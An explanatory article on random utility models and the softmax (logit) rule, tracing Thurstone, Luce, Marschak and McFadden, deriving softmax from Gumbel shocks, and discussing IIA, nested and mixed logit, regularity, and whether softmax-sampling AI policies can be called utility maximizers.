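# Random utility models and softmax choice: what it means to call a randomized policy a utility maximizer

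## What is a random utility model?

A random utility model is a mathematical description of choices that vary. Each option has a utility, a number for how good it is to the chooser. Part of that number changes at random from one occasion to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option has the highest total at the time. Economists use these models to predict how many commuters will take the train, and psychologists use them to study judgments such as which of two tones is louder. One of these models exactly reproduces the softmax rule, a formula that many AI systems use to turn scores into probabilities when picking an action or the next word of a text. Engineers would call such a system a randomized policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible action a probability, but an economist could also describe it as a maximizer whose utility fluctuates. It is unclear whether the economist's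 description adds anything to the engineer's.

Random utility models grew out of the fact that a person who faces the same options twice often chooses differently, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak noted this in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). Textbook utility maximization allows it only when the options have exactly equal utility. If tea has a higher utility than coffee, the chooser takes tea every time.

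Davidson and Marschak considered several ways to defend the theory. A defender can call the deviations mistakes and keep the theory as a standard for how people ought to choose. He can deny that the options were the same, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes may be different goods. He can also treat each reversal as indifference, though Davidson and Marschak expected that indifference would then be nearly universal. Some experimenters had already used probabilities to measure preference, counting a subject as indifferent when he picked each option half the time, but Davidson and Marschak put probabilities into the axioms. Random utility models do the same by making the utilities random.

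### Definitions and an example

A menu is the set of options available at one choice. A choice rule is a function that gives, for every menu, the probability of choosing each option in it. Ordinary maximization is the special case in which one option on each menu has probability 1. A random utility model is a choice rule that arises as follows: draw a whole utility function at random from some distribution, then choose the option that this function ranks highest. For an option a on a menu A,

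p(a, A) = Pr(U(a) ≥ U(b) for every b in A).

The distribution of utilities must be the same for every menu. Otherwise any pattern of choices would fit the definition, because we could choose a different distribution for each menu to match what the chooser did there.

Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, gives a toy example with three options and five occasions. The first option has utility 3 every time, the second has utility 2 every time, and the third has utility 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two. The chooser takes the option with the highest utility on each occasion, and so chooses the first with probability 3/5, the third with probability 2/5, and the second never. Squaring all the utilities changes none of these choices, because only their order on each occasion matters. At this level of generality, the utilities don't measure how much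 better one option is than another.

Applied work nearly always splits each utility into a fixed part and a random part, U(a) = v(a) + ε(a), where v is the systematic utility and ε is the shock. For example, a commuter with three ways to get to work might have the following shocks on two mornings.

| | Train | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic utility v | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Monday's shocks | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
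| Monday's totals | 1.7 | **2.2** | 0.4 |
| Tuesday's shocks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tuesday's totals | **2.5** | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on Monday and the train on Tuesday, although the options and their systematic utilities are the same on both days. A random utility model explains the switch by a change in the random terms. Each morning, the commuter chooses the option with the highest total utility, which is the sum of its systematic utility and its random term.

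How often each option wins depends on the distribution of the shocks. If they are independent draws from a particular bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the softmax rule:

p(a, A) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(b)), with the sum running over every b in A.

With β = 1 the commuter takes the train with probability 0.67, the bus with 0.24 and the bicycle with 0.09. At β = 3 the train's share rises to 0.95, and as β falls toward zero all three shares approach one third. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, and its reciprocal is the "temperature" setting that users of language models often see. A large β corresponds to small shocks. Batley notes that multiplying the systematic utilities and the shocks by the same positive number changes no choice, so only their relative size matters. Unlike in the toy case, the differences between utilities now matter too, so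 squaring the commuter's v would change the probabilities.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

The oldest version comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago was studying how people compare weights, shades of gray and samples of handwriting, and he started from the fact that an observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. He concluded, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), that whatever goes on in the observer in response to a stimulus must fluctuate. He named it the "discriminal process" and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. Each stimulus then has a most common value on a mental scale, S, and a spread around it, σ. The observer judges that the first stimulus exceeds the second whenever its momentary value is higher. Thurstone's law recovers the distance between two stimuli from the frequency of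 the verdicts:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the standard normal quantile of the observed share of verdicts for the first stimulus. In the simplest case, Case V, all the spreads are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated. If S is then one spread higher for the first stimulus than for the second, the observer favours the first about 76% of the time. In modern terms, S is the systematic utility and the fluctuation is a normally distributed shock.

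In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started from observable choice probabilities rather than a hidden process. His choice axiom restricts these probabilities and implies that each option has a positive weight, and that its probability on any menu is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on that menu. If the weights are written as exp(βv), this is the softmax rule. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce's book had a table showing that his predictions for choices between two options were almost the same as those of Thurstone's Case V. Replacing Thurstone's normal shocks with Gumbel ones makes the agreement exact on menus of any size.

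Block and Marschak (1959) gave the general definition, which assumes no particular distribution for the shocks, in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. Only the order of the utilities matters on a given occasion, so drawing a utility function is equivalent to drawing a ranking of all the options, the "random ordering" of the title. The probability of choosing an option is the total probability of the rankings that put it above everything else on the menu.

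Daniel McFadden made random utility models a practical tool for economists, most famously in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. Econometricians call the softmax rule "logit". Standard demand theory dealt with quantities that vary smoothly, such as pounds of butter, and was poorly suited to choices between separate options, such as car or bus. As McFadden later described it in ACCESS Magazine, his idea was that people's tastes differ, and that the costs and other attributes of the options determine the point in the distribution of tastes where people switch from one option to another. The fraction of people on each side of that point gives the choice probabilities.

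### Whose randomness is it?

McFadden changed the interpretation of the randomness, which Thurstone, and Block and Marschak, had located in one person's repeated choices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that the psychological tradition treats individual choice as intrinsically probabilistic, while McFadden treats it as deterministic and attributes the uncertainty to what the analyst does not know about the people and the options. For example, if the analyst records a commuter's age, income and fare but not that she gets sick on buses, her dislike of buses goes into the shock.

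Batley calls the switch between a population's choices and one person's repeated choices "somewhat innocuous" in theoretical terms, and he is right about the formulas. If 67% of a town's commuters take the train, the equations are the same as for one commuter who takes it on 67% of mornings. But the two cases support different conclusions about rationality. In the town, every commuter may have a stable ranking and act on it each day, so that choices vary only between people. The single commuter's choice varies from day to day, and we can call her a maximizer only if we say that what she maximizes changes too.

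Thurstone had extended his law from one person to a group decades before McFadden made the same step. He wrote that the law "applies fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer", and that extending it to a group in which each member judges once requires the further assumption that perceptions across the group follow a normal curve. He thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices for or against some feature of the specimens split the group.

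A single AI policy is in the same position as the lone commuter. Given a fixed prompt, a language model computes a list of probabilities that its operator can read. The only unknown is what the random number generator will produce next, so no hidden taste is missing from the analyst's records. Treating each state of the generator as a separate person with their own tastes would only relabel the randomness, because nothing in that state carries over to later choices as a dislike of buses does. McFadden's kind of ignorance does play a part when an analyst pools answers to prompts that differ in unrecorded ways, but it doesn't explain the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed. So the econometricians' reason for calling choosers rational, that each has a stable ranking and follows it, does not apply to the policy.

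A random utility model can fit one person's choices even when that person doesn't choose rationally, according to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023). The paper gives the example of a politician who tosses a coin each time an issue comes up to decide whether to act as a staunch Republican or an astute socialist. A random utility model with two utility functions fits this politician perfectly, but few people would call the behaviour rational. The paper also examines 26 subjects from earlier choice experiments. A random utility model fitted the choices of four subjects who violated even a weak form of transitivity, which requires that if a is chosen over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then a is chosen over c at least half the time.

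The softmax rule does much better on their measure, which tests whether a chooser's behaviour on large menus agrees with its behaviour on pairs. Softmax gets the top grade, and so does a chooser who picks every option with equal probability, since it behaves like a maximizer who is indifferent among them. A chooser can therefore get the top grade without preferring any option to another.

### Expected utility and the money pump

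So far each option has led to a known outcome, but most arguments about rational agents concern lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An expected utility maximizer ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of one fixed utility over outcomes. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for the website Arbital, gives an example. Someone values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. A stranger offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, then give them one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, which is more than the one apple they would give up, so an expected utility maximizer trades.

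John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this kind of ranking follows from four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers a to b and b to c prefers a to c.
- Continuity: if a is better than b and b better than c, some mixture of a and c is exactly as good as b.
- Independence: if a is better than b, then a chance of a is better than the same chance of b, whatever the agent gets otherwise, so long as that is the same in both cases.

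An agent meets all four conditions exactly when some utility function makes it an expected utility maximizer. The conditions concern a single, unchanging ranking, so Davidson and Marschak objected to using the theory to describe people who waver. Each draw from a random utility model gives a new ranking. Each of these rankings can be complete and transitive even if no single ranking accounts for the agent's behaviour over time.

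The usual argument for meeting the conditions is the money pump, a series of trades, each accepted by the agent, that leaves it with what it had and less money. In the essay's version, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then swaps the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom. He has his mushroom slice back and is a penny poorer. He has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse by his own preferences than another available strategy, which here was to keep the slice and the penny.

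*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* generalizes from cases like this. It argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities, so an agent that cannot be seen as maximizing expected utility is giving something up needlessly. This claim concerns the agent's behaviour and does not require it to represent utilities or probabilities internally. The essay grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a machine much more capable than its observers would still look coherent to them. People dispute how much the underlying theorems prove.

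### Two theses about softmax policies

On one view, softmax policies are coherent maximizers. Gumbel shocks yield the softmax rule exactly, so every choice maximizes the policy's utility at that moment, and the randomness is just noise in the utility. If so, whatever holds of expected utility maximizers should also hold of softmax policies, apart from the effects of the noise. Ok and Tserenjigmid report that many decision theorists seem to believe, more generally, that any random utility model describes a rational individual. Their politician example was meant to cast doubt on that belief.

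The objection that a random utility model can fit any behavior, and is therefore empty, holds only for a single menu. Suppose the choice probabilities on one menu are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If β = 1 and each option's systematic utility is the logarithm of its probability, the softmax rule returns those same probabilities. By this method a fair die is a random utility maximizer with equal systematic utility for all six faces, but describing it this way teaches us nothing about the die. When the same options appear on several menus, one distribution of utilities has to account for the choices on all of them, and for some patterns of choice no such distribution exists.

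Another possible view is that a random utility model rules out much behaviour but does not make the chooser an expected utility maximizer.

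## Why do Gumbel shocks produce exactly the softmax rule?

The claim that a softmax policy maximizes a fluctuating utility rests on a short calculation with the Gumbel distribution. The cumulative function of this distribution gives the probability that a shock comes out below x, and it has one exponential inside another:

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

The standard Gumbel density is f(x) = exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), which peaks at zero, drops steeply on the left and falls slowly on the right. A shock above 3 occurs about once in 20 draws, and a shock below −3 about twice in a billion. The mean is 0.577 (Euler's constant) and the standard deviation is about 1.28.

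### The derivation

Take the commuter again, with systematic utilities of 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for the bicycle, and an independent Gumbel shock for each option every morning. To find how often option i wins, start with the mornings on which its total utility is exactly t. Its shock must then equal t − vᵢ. The option wins if every other total is below t, so each other option k must have a shock below t − vₖ. The shocks are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and integrating over all values of t gives

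p(i) = ∫ f(t − vᵢ) · Π F(t − vₖ) dt, with the product running over every k other than i.

This holds for any independent shocks with a density. The Gumbel distribution makes the integral easy, because exp(−(t − vₖ)) equals exp(vₖ) · exp(−t), and so

F(t − vₖ) = exp(−exp(vₖ) · exp(−t)).

When several such factors are multiplied, their exponents add. The density of option i supplies one more factor of the same kind, with exp(vᵢ) · exp(−t) in front. If S stands for the sum of exp(vₖ) over the whole menu, including i, the expression inside the integral becomes

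exp(vᵢ) · exp(−t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)).

The function exp(−S · exp(−t)) increases from 0 to 1 as t runs from minus infinity to infinity, so its derivative, S · exp(−t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)), integrates to 1. The expression above is this derivative multiplied by exp(vᵢ)/S, so its integral is exp(vᵢ)/S, which is the softmax rule with β = 1.

For the commuter, exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives her earlier probabilities more precisely: 66.5% for the train, 24.5% for the bus and 9.0% for the bicycle.

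The psychologists Holman and Marley found a quicker proof, which Yellott reproduces. If ε is a Gumbel shock, then exp(−ε) has the same distribution as the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. Picking the largest v + ε is the same as picking the smallest exp(−v) · exp(−ε), so the chosen option is the one with the shortest waiting time. An option's waiting time ends at an average rate of exp(v), which is 7.39 per unit of time for the train, 2.72 for the bus and 1 for the bicycle. Each option has the shortest waiting time with probability proportional to its rate, which is the softmax rule.

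### The scale of utility

Multiplying the shocks by a number σ makes the choice probabilities proportional to exp(v/σ), so the inverse temperature β is 1/σ. *Discrete Choice with Random Utility* (Mukoyama, 2019) derives this by working through the integral. The formula depends only on the product βv, so we cannot use choices to separate the scale of the utilities from the size of the shocks.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from numerical rewards, doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that a claim about the right temperature is therefore meaningless until the scale of the rewards is fixed. Similarly, when developers train a language model on human feedback, they choose a scale for the learned reward and a coefficient for the penalty on drifting from the original model. Only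 the ratio of the two matters, so a search over both covers the same policies many times.

### The value of the best option

The derivation also shows how much total utility the chooser gets. Summing the expression inside the integral over all the options gives the density of the highest total, which is a Gumbel density shifted to the right by log S. Its mean is

E[max] = log Σ exp(vₖ) + 0.577.

Mukoyama's version lacks the 0.577 because he centers his shocks at zero. The commuter's highest total averages 2.41 + 0.58 ≈ 2.98. If she took the train every morning regardless of the shocks, she would average 2.58, so responding to them raises her average by about 0.41.

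The winning total also has the same distribution whichever option wins, because the expression inside the integral for option i is pᵢ times the density of the highest total. On the rare mornings when the commuter cycles, her total utility averages 2.98, the same as when she takes the train. The bicycle has a systematic utility of zero, so all of that comes from its shock, while the train's shock averages only 0.98 on the mornings when she takes it. In general, option i's shock averages 0.577 − log pᵢ when it is chosen, so options that win less often have larger average shocks when they do win, which exactly offsets their lower systematic utility.

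Whether she does better than someone who always takes the train therefore depends on whether the shocks count as part of what is good for her. If they do, cycling is at least as good as taking the train on the days when she cycles, and she gains 0.41 a morning over someone who always takes the train. If only the systematic part counts, her average is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.58, and she loses 0.42 a morning by not always taking the train. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which description is right.

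### Why no other distribution works

Luce knew in 1959 that, for pairs of options, his rule fits a model with independent shocks if the difference between the two shocks follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative function is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown two years earlier that no other distribution of differences works. Luce did not settle which shocks have logistic differences, or whether any shocks reproduce his rule on larger menus. Holman and Marley proved that Gumbel shocks do both. When Luce and Patrick Suppes reported the proof in 1965, they conjectured that no other reasonably well-behaved shock distribution would work.

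McFadden and Yellott each proved versions of this conjecture in the early 1970s, with extra technical assumptions about the distribution. McFadden's assumption holds, for example, if the distribution's Fourier transform is never zero. In 1977, Yellott proved a theorem without these assumptions. It covers models in which the shocks are independent and identically distributed, and their differences vary continuously over the whole number line. With three or more options, such a model is equivalent to Luce's rule on all menus if and only if the shocks are Gumbel, up to a change of scale and a constant shift.

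The theorem needs three options because choices from pairs do not identify the distribution of the shocks. The simplest counterexample reverses the sign of every Gumbel shock, so that the long tail is on the left. The difference between two reversed shocks is still logistic, so the commuter's choice probabilities for any pair stay the same (she still picks the train over the bus 73.1% of the time), but her probabilities for the full menu change.

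| Shocks | Train | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Gumbel with signs reversed | 70.2% | 24.5% | 5.3% |

The bicycle is chosen only if its utility, including the shock, exceeds that of both better options. This usually requires a large positive shock to the bicycle's utility, and reversed shocks are rarely large and positive.

The same asymmetry matters if the commuter uses her morning totals to name her worst option. With ordinary Gumbel shocks she names the bicycle 70.2% of the time, whereas a softmax rule applied to the negated utilities would give 66.5%. Luce had already noticed this kind of mismatch. In *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, de Palma and Kilani (2023) prove that if best and worst choices come from the same random ranking, both can follow Luce's rule only when every option is equally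 likely.

In 1964, R. G. Laha constructed another distribution, besides the sign-reversed Gumbel, that has logistic differences and so matches Luce's rule on pairs. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. But it shows that shocks can match Luce's rule on pairs without being Gumbel or sign-reversed Gumbel.

Yellott's proof uses the characteristic function c(t) of the shocks, a Fourier transform that uniquely determines a distribution. Pair choices determine only c(t) · c(−t), which gives the strength of each frequency but not its phase. Choices from three options determine c(s) · c(t) · c(−s − t). Suppose a second distribution, with characteristic function g, gives the same products, and let h = g/c. Then h(s) · h(t) = h(s + t) for all s and t, and the only solutions possible for a ratio of characteristic functions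 have the form h(t) = exp(ibt). Multiplying c by this factor adds the constant b to every shock, which affects no choice. Because the argument divides by c, it requires that c is never zero, which Yellott verifies for the Gumbel distribution.

Yellott also gives a more intuitive reason to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Now suppose there are k identical copies of each drink, and the person still takes only one drink in total. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not change. Yellott proves that, among the models covered by his theorem, only those with Gumbel shocks have this property for every k.

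The largest of k Gumbel shocks is also a Gumbel shock, shifted up by log k. All three drinks get the same shift, so their comparison is unaffected. If shocks are instead confined to a finite interval, the largest shock among many copies of a drink is close to the upper limit for every drink. The person then almost always takes the drink with the highest systematic utility.

### Are the shocks really there?

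The theorem assumes that the shocks are independent. Yellott concludes that without this assumption "there is no hope of identifying their distribution" from choices. Suppose the commuter's mood adds the same random amount to all three of her utilities each morning. Her shocks are now correlated and need not be Gumbel, but her choices still follow the softmax rule because the mood cancels out of every comparison. De Palma and Kilani give a family of examples in which each utility still has a Gumbel distribution and a separate parameter sets the correlation between the utilities. The softmax probabilities hold at every value of that parameter.

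In a language model, the shocks come from the sampling step. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) state that sampling from the softmax distribution is equivalent to adding a Gumbel shock, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total.

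A programmer can do exactly this with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the code draws a uniform random number r between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log r), which has a Gumbel distribution. It multiplies the result by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the largest total, so it literally maximizes a randomly perturbed score.

Other samplers produce the same probabilities without any such maximization. One lays the softmax probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, draws a single random number, and returns the option whose segment contains it. For the commuter's menu, the train occupies 0 to 0.665, the bus 0.665 to 0.910, and the bicycle the rest, so a draw of 0.70 selects the bus.

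Suppose we now remove the bicycle and rerun both samplers with the same random numbers. In the Gumbel version, removing a losing option can't change the winner, because the remaining totals stay the same. In the segment version, the train's segment grows to 0.731, so the draw of 0.70 now selects the train instead of the bus. No utility function ranks the bus highest among all three options and the train highest among the remaining two. So for any draw between 0.665 and 0.731, the segment sampler isn't choosing by a fixed ranking.

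Both samplers still count as random utility models, because the definition concerns only the probabilities on each menu, not the process that produces them. An observer who sees only ordinary outputs cannot tell the samplers apart, but someone who reruns the code with the same random numbers and a different menu can.

This undermines the idea that the shocks are a policy's passing tastes. If they were, an operator could change or remove those tastes by replacing the sampling code, without altering the model's weights or any output probability. Buchanan and Foster describe the random part of their representation as decoding noise and look for the model's preferences in the logits. When a model's weights are public, they can read the logits directly, whereas an econometrician has to infer systematic utility from choices under an assumed shock distribution.

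Earlier writers also noticed that the shocks are optional. Yellott observes that someone who accepts Luce's axiom gets the same predictions without them, which makes the hidden process "redundant excess baggage". McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit formula without reference to any theory of choice.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

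The softmax rule does make a strong prediction about how choices change from one menu to another. Dividing the probabilities of two options cancels the sum in the denominator:

p(a, A) / p(b, A) = exp(β(v(a) − v(b))).

The ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on the rest of the menu, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The commuter is 2.72 times as likely to take the train as the bus, with or without a bicycle. If someone steals her bicycle, the bicycle's 9% share goes to the other two options in proportion to their existing shares, giving 73.1% for the train and 26.9% for the bus.

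Pitis values this property in artificial agents because it lets a designer add or remove actions without changing the relative probabilities of the others. Another common rule, ε-greedy, lacks it. An ε-greedy agent picks at random from the whole menu with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the best action. Suppose ε is 10% and the menu is bus and bicycle, with the bus the better option. The agent then chooses the bus 95% of the time and the bicycle 5%. If a train better than both is added, the bus and bicycle fall to 3.3% each. The bus was 19 times as likely as the bicycle, and now they are equally likely.

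IIA doesn't hold for random utility models in general. Pitis gives an example with Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws a plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose a is worth 2 or 5 and b is worth 0 or 4, independently and with equal chances, while c is certainly worth 3. With only a and b available, the agent picks a in three of the four equally likely cases, so a is three times as likely as b. With c also available, the agent picks a in two cases, b in one and c in one, so a is only twice as likely as b. The ratio changes because the agent picks c only when a and b both draw their low values, and in that case it would otherwise have picked a.

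### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to IIA goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960 and is usually illustrated with buses. Suppose a traveler is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its color. Presumably the traveler still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses. But under the softmax rule, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the blue bus must be as likely as the red one. Each option therefore gets one third, so adding the blue bus reduces the car's share from one half to one third.

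The softmax rule goes wrong here because it gives each bus its own independent shock. Whatever makes the traveler favor the bus on a given day, such as rain or a lack of parking, applies to buses of both colors. The larger of two independent Gumbel shocks is higher than a single one by log 2 on average, so the traveler chooses the bus more often just because it is listed twice. The cups of coffee and tea did not cause this problem because every drink had the same number of copies.

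Pitis applies the objection to language models. Suppose a model chooses among 11 responses of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of each other, and the eleventh makes a different point. The softmax rule gives each response probability 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the different point gets 9%. The model would be ten times as likely to express the paraphrased point just because there are ten wordings of it.

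Lowering the paraphrases' utilities corrects the split only for a particular menu. With β = 1, reducing the utility of each of the ten paraphrases by log 10 restores an even split between the two ideas. If nine of the paraphrases then disappear, the remaining one gets 9% and the different point gets 91%.

Near-duplicates can also distort training. Developers fit reward models to human comparisons, usually assuming a softmax rule for pairs of responses, and then use them to train language models. Xu and colleagues, whom Pitis cites, found that reward models trained this way systematically misrank responses when one category has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

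### Nested and mixed logit

Economists responded to Debreu's objection by relaxing the assumption of independent shocks. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model in which shocks can be correlated. If the two buses have almost the same shock, their utilities rise and fall together, and the second bus takes most of its passengers from the first. The probabilities in this model take more computation because they no longer have a simple formula like softmax.

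Nested logit, which McFadden developed in the same period, keeps a simple formula by sorting the options into groups called nests. Within nest k, the choice follows a softmax rule with its own inverse temperature βₖ. The value of the nest as a whole is

Wₖ = (1/βₖ) · log Σ exp(βₖ v(b)), with the sum running over every b in the nest,

which is the expected-maximum formula again, without the constant. The probability of choosing nest k is proportional to exp(μWₖ), where μ controls how readily the chooser switches between nests. If μ equals βₖ for every nest, the model reduces to ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, options in the same nest compete mainly with one another.

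If the ten paraphrases in Pitis's example form one nest and the different point forms another, the odds in favor of the paraphrases are 10 raised to the power μ/βₖ. When μ equals βₖ, the paraphrases get 91% of the probability, as before. When μ is half of βₖ, they get 76%, and as the ratio approaches zero, their share falls toward 50%. But someone has to decide in advance which options belong in the same nest, which is easy for buses of different colors but harder for sentences that partly overlap in meaning.

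Mixed logit needs no nests. It is an average of many softmax rules with different systematic utilities:

p(a, A) = average over v of [exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))].

Each of these rules satisfies IIA, but their average generally doesn't. Suppose the car always has a systematic utility of 0, and both buses have 5 on half of all days and −5 on the other half. With one bus available, the traveler takes it 50% of the time. With two, the traveler takes a bus 50.5% of the time and the car 49.5%, which is close to what critics of softmax such as Debreu would expect. The bus share barely rises because the buses share most of their variation in utility and differ only in their small independent shocks.

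McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that this kind of averaging, called mixed logit, can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild regularity conditions. For a finite set of options without ties, the basic idea is to draw a utility function from the original model and multiply it by a very large number. A softmax rule with these larger utilities almost always picks the option that the drawn function ranks highest, so averaging over many draws gives nearly the same probabilities as the original model.

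In his textbook, Kenneth Train lists three limits of standard logit that mixed logit removes. Mixed logit lets tastes vary at random, new options take share from existing ones in any pattern, and unobserved influences persist over time. If the commuter's shocks are drawn independently each morning, her choice on Monday gives no information about her choice on Tuesday beyond what the systematic utilities imply. Mixed logit can include a lasting taste for buses that affects her choice on both days.

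The theorem requires enough freedom in how the utilities vary. Much applied work uses a narrower model, random coefficients logit, in which utility is a weighted sum of an option's measured attributes and only the weights vary. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this model from mixed logit in general. Suppose people choose between a cold, a mild and a hot room, scored 0, 1 and 2, and each person's utility is some weight w times the score. Among people with weight w, the mild room's share is 1/(exp(−w) + 1 + exp(w)), which is at most one third for any w. An average of such shares can't exceed one third either, so the model fits badly if everybody likes mild rooms. Adding the square of the score as a second attribute would fix this example.

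McFadden and Train showed that unrestricted mixed logit can approximate any pattern of choices that a random utility model meeting their conditions can produce, whatever the distribution of that model's shocks.

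## Can every pattern of random choice be explained as random utility maximization?

Any pattern of random choice from a single menu can be explained as random utility maximization. Suppose a chooser takes option i with probability pᵢ. For each option, we pick one ranking that puts it first, with the others below it in any order, and draw that ranking with probability pᵢ. Option i is then ranked first with probability pᵢ, so this random utility model fits. If none of the probabilities is zero, Gumbel shocks with vᵢ = log pᵢ also work. Fitting each menu separately in this way would explain any choice rule, but the definition requires one distribution of utilities for all menus.

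Even that requirement rules nothing out if the menus have no options in common. We can draw a winner for each menu independently, using the observed choice probabilities, and then pick any ranking of all the options that puts each winner first in its menu. Such menus are common in reinforcement learning. Suppose a delivery robot can turn left or right at the hospital, and left or right at the school. The two left turns lead to different places, so it is natural to count them as different options. Each state then has its own menu, and any policy is a random utility model. To test whether the robot maximizes random utility, an engineer would have to block one of its actions and see what it does in the same state, or argue that actions in different states are the same option.

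Choices from some overlapping menus also cannot refute random utility maximization. Suppose the commuter chooses between the train and the bus on some days and between the train and the bicycle on others. The probability of choosing the train can take any value in each menu, because we can draw the two choices independently and every combination of choices agrees with some ranking. Random utility maximization restricts the probabilities when one menu contains another, or when the menus form a loop.

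### Regularity

Suppose the commuter takes the bus on a morning when all three options are available. In a random utility model, the bus had the highest utility of the three that morning, so she would also have taken it if someone had stolen her bicycle. The mornings when the bus wins on the full menu are therefore among the mornings when it would win on a smaller one. In general,

p(a, B) ≤ p(a, A) for every menu B that contains all of A.

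This property, called regularity, means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The argument holds for any distribution of the utilities, whether the shocks are correlated or independent. Regularity is much weaker than IIA, which also requires the old options to lose probability in proportion to their shares.

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) retells Luce and Raiffa's story of a diner who violates regularity. He orders chicken when the only alternative is steak, but orders steak when the menu also offers frogs' legs, which he dislikes. Adding frogs' legs to the menu raises the probability that he orders steak from 0 to 1. He may have a good reason, since a kitchen that can prepare frogs' legs can probably cook a decent steak. The longer menu changes what he believes about the steak, so his utilities depend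 on the menu. A violation of regularity rules out a random utility model over the dishes as listed, but it doesn't show that the chooser is foolish.

Other violations do seem to harm the chooser. For example, a saver might be more likely to leave her money in a current account when a bank offers thirty funds than when it offers three. Economists call this choice overload. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) defines it as a violation of regularity that makes the chooser worse off.

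Regularity excludes most choice rules, even with three options. On the full menu, the commuter takes the train 66.5% of the time, the bus 24.5% and the bicycle 9.0%. Without the bicycle, the train must get at least 66.5% and the bus at least 24.5%, so the train's share must be between 66.5% and 75.5%, a range as wide as the bicycle's 9.0% share. The ranges for the other two pairs are 24.5 and 66.5 percentage points wide. If we picked the three pairwise probabilities uniformly at random, the probability that all three fall within their ranges would be 0.665 × 0.245 × 0.090, or about 1.5%. If we also pick the full-menu shares at random, with every split equally likely, the average probability is 1 in 60.

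### The Block–Marschak inequalities

With three options, regularity is also sufficient for a random utility model, because the probability of every ranking can then be calculated from the choice probabilities. The commuter takes the train 73.1% of the time when the bicycle is missing and 66.5% when it is available. The difference of 6.6 percentage points is the share of mornings when the commuter prefers the bicycle to the train and the train to the bus. The same subtraction works for the other five rankings.

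| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Train, bus, bicycle | Bus without the train, minus bus on the full menu: 73.1% − 24.5% | 48.6% |
| Train, bicycle, bus | Bicycle without the train, minus bicycle on the full menu: 26.9% − 9.0% | 17.9% |
| Bus, train, bicycle | Train without the bus, minus train on the full menu: 88.1% − 66.5% | 21.6% |
| Bus, bicycle, train | Bicycle without the bus, minus bicycle on the full menu: 11.9% − 9.0% | 2.9% |
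| Bicycle, train, bus | Train without the bicycle, minus train on the full menu: 73.1% − 66.5% | 6.6% |
| Bicycle, bus, train | Bus without the bicycle, minus bus on the full menu: 26.9% − 24.5% | 2.4% |

The six numbers add up to 100%, and drawing rankings with these probabilities reproduces all her choice probabilities. If regularity failed, one of the rankings would have a negative probability, so no random utility model would fit.

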